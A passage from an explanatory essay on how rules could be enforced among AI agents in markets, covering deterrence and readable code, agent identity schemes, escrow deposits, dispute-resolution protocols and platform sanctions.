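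Another reason to doubt that competition would favor retaliation is that deterrence collapses in Berger and De Silva's model when records are long. An agent's code can reveal even more than a long record, because it may give the exact probability that the agent will fight. Owners would then have little reason to set that probability much above the minimum that deters, and deterrence could collapse among AI agents too.

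This is an inference, since the model has no readable programs. The collapse also depends on attackers having to give something up to check. If an attacker could read every program instantly without giving anything up, he would have no reason to stop checking, and defenders might stay safe while threatening to fight only slightly more than a quarter of the time. Readable code therefore seems most likely to help if it is short and verifiable and attackers give up nothing to inspect it, and few of today's agents have code like that.

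### Who could enforce the rules instead?

Most proposals start by identifying agents. Chan and colleagues distinguish an agent ID, which identifies one running copy of an agent, from identity binding, which links the agent to a person or company. Binding works somewhat like a license plate, in that a trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name secret and reveal it only in a serious dispute. A court could then still reach an attacker who had abandoned his account.

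Such systems were still taking shape in late 2026. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports an official's statement that the US government had no unified way of identifying agents across its departments. In October, the US standards agency NIST published guidance titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Flanagan writes that the subject kept coming up at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. One risk, according to Chan and colleagues, is that leaked records could help attackers find valuable targets.

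Not every agent needs a permanent identifier. Tomašev and colleagues describe one type of identifier for disposable agents that do a single task and another for agents that handle valuable business over a long time. To stop one person from posing as many, they suggest that certain schemes require proof that each account belongs to a different person. A market could then let disposable agents buy train tickets but not hold a stranger's money.

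**Escrow** protects a buyer without anyone having to find the cheat. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, describes an arrangement in which a third party holds the payment while the seller's agent works. An evaluator checks the result, and the third party then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. If the payment is worth 1 and the evaluator wrongly approves worthless work 10 percent of the time, a cheating seller would still gain 0.1 on average. Requiring a deposit of just over 0.11, which the seller would lose whenever the evaluator rejected the work, would make cheating unprofitable.

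*The Agent Economy* proposes letting agents use their reputations as collateral. This could help honest agents that have no money, but a reputation is poor collateral if its owner can easily replace it. Escrow also requires an evaluator who can judge the work. CryptoSlate argues that the large payment companies have focused on proving what an agent had permission to spend, which doesn't show whether it got what it paid for.

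**Dispute resolution** faces the same gap. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol from one company that no standards body has adopted, separates proof that a transaction took place from proof that it satisfied the contract. For example, a signed record can show that an agent delivered a report at noon, but not whether the report was any good. The American Arbitration Association's standard, the Legal Context Protocol, lets agents find and verify the terms of a deal, the law that governs it and the procedure for disputes. Google and IBM are among its founding contributors. The protocol would make it easier to bring a case, but someone would still have to decide the case and collect the money.

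**Platform sanctions** can work much faster. Tomašev and colleagues propose that marketplaces issue signed credentials to agents with good records, and that regulators be able to revoke the credentials of those that break the rules or expel them from the network. Other AI agents might monitor transactions, since people would be too slow. Expulsion is a serious threat if a marketplace has most of the customers and the offender can't return under a new name. But the ability to expel users also gives the marketplace great power over them, which it can abuse by favoring its own agents, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues' corrupt platform did.

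The order in which these institutions arrive could matter, because an ID system that makes identities last also makes a reputation for toughness more valuable. In the break-even example, fighting never pays when *δ* is 0.8, even without an authority. If IDs raised *δ* to 0.95 and nothing else changed, fighting would pay unless an authority succeeded at least 62 percent of the time. AI agents with permanent IDs but no escrow or working way to settle disputes would be closer to the herder's position than they are now.
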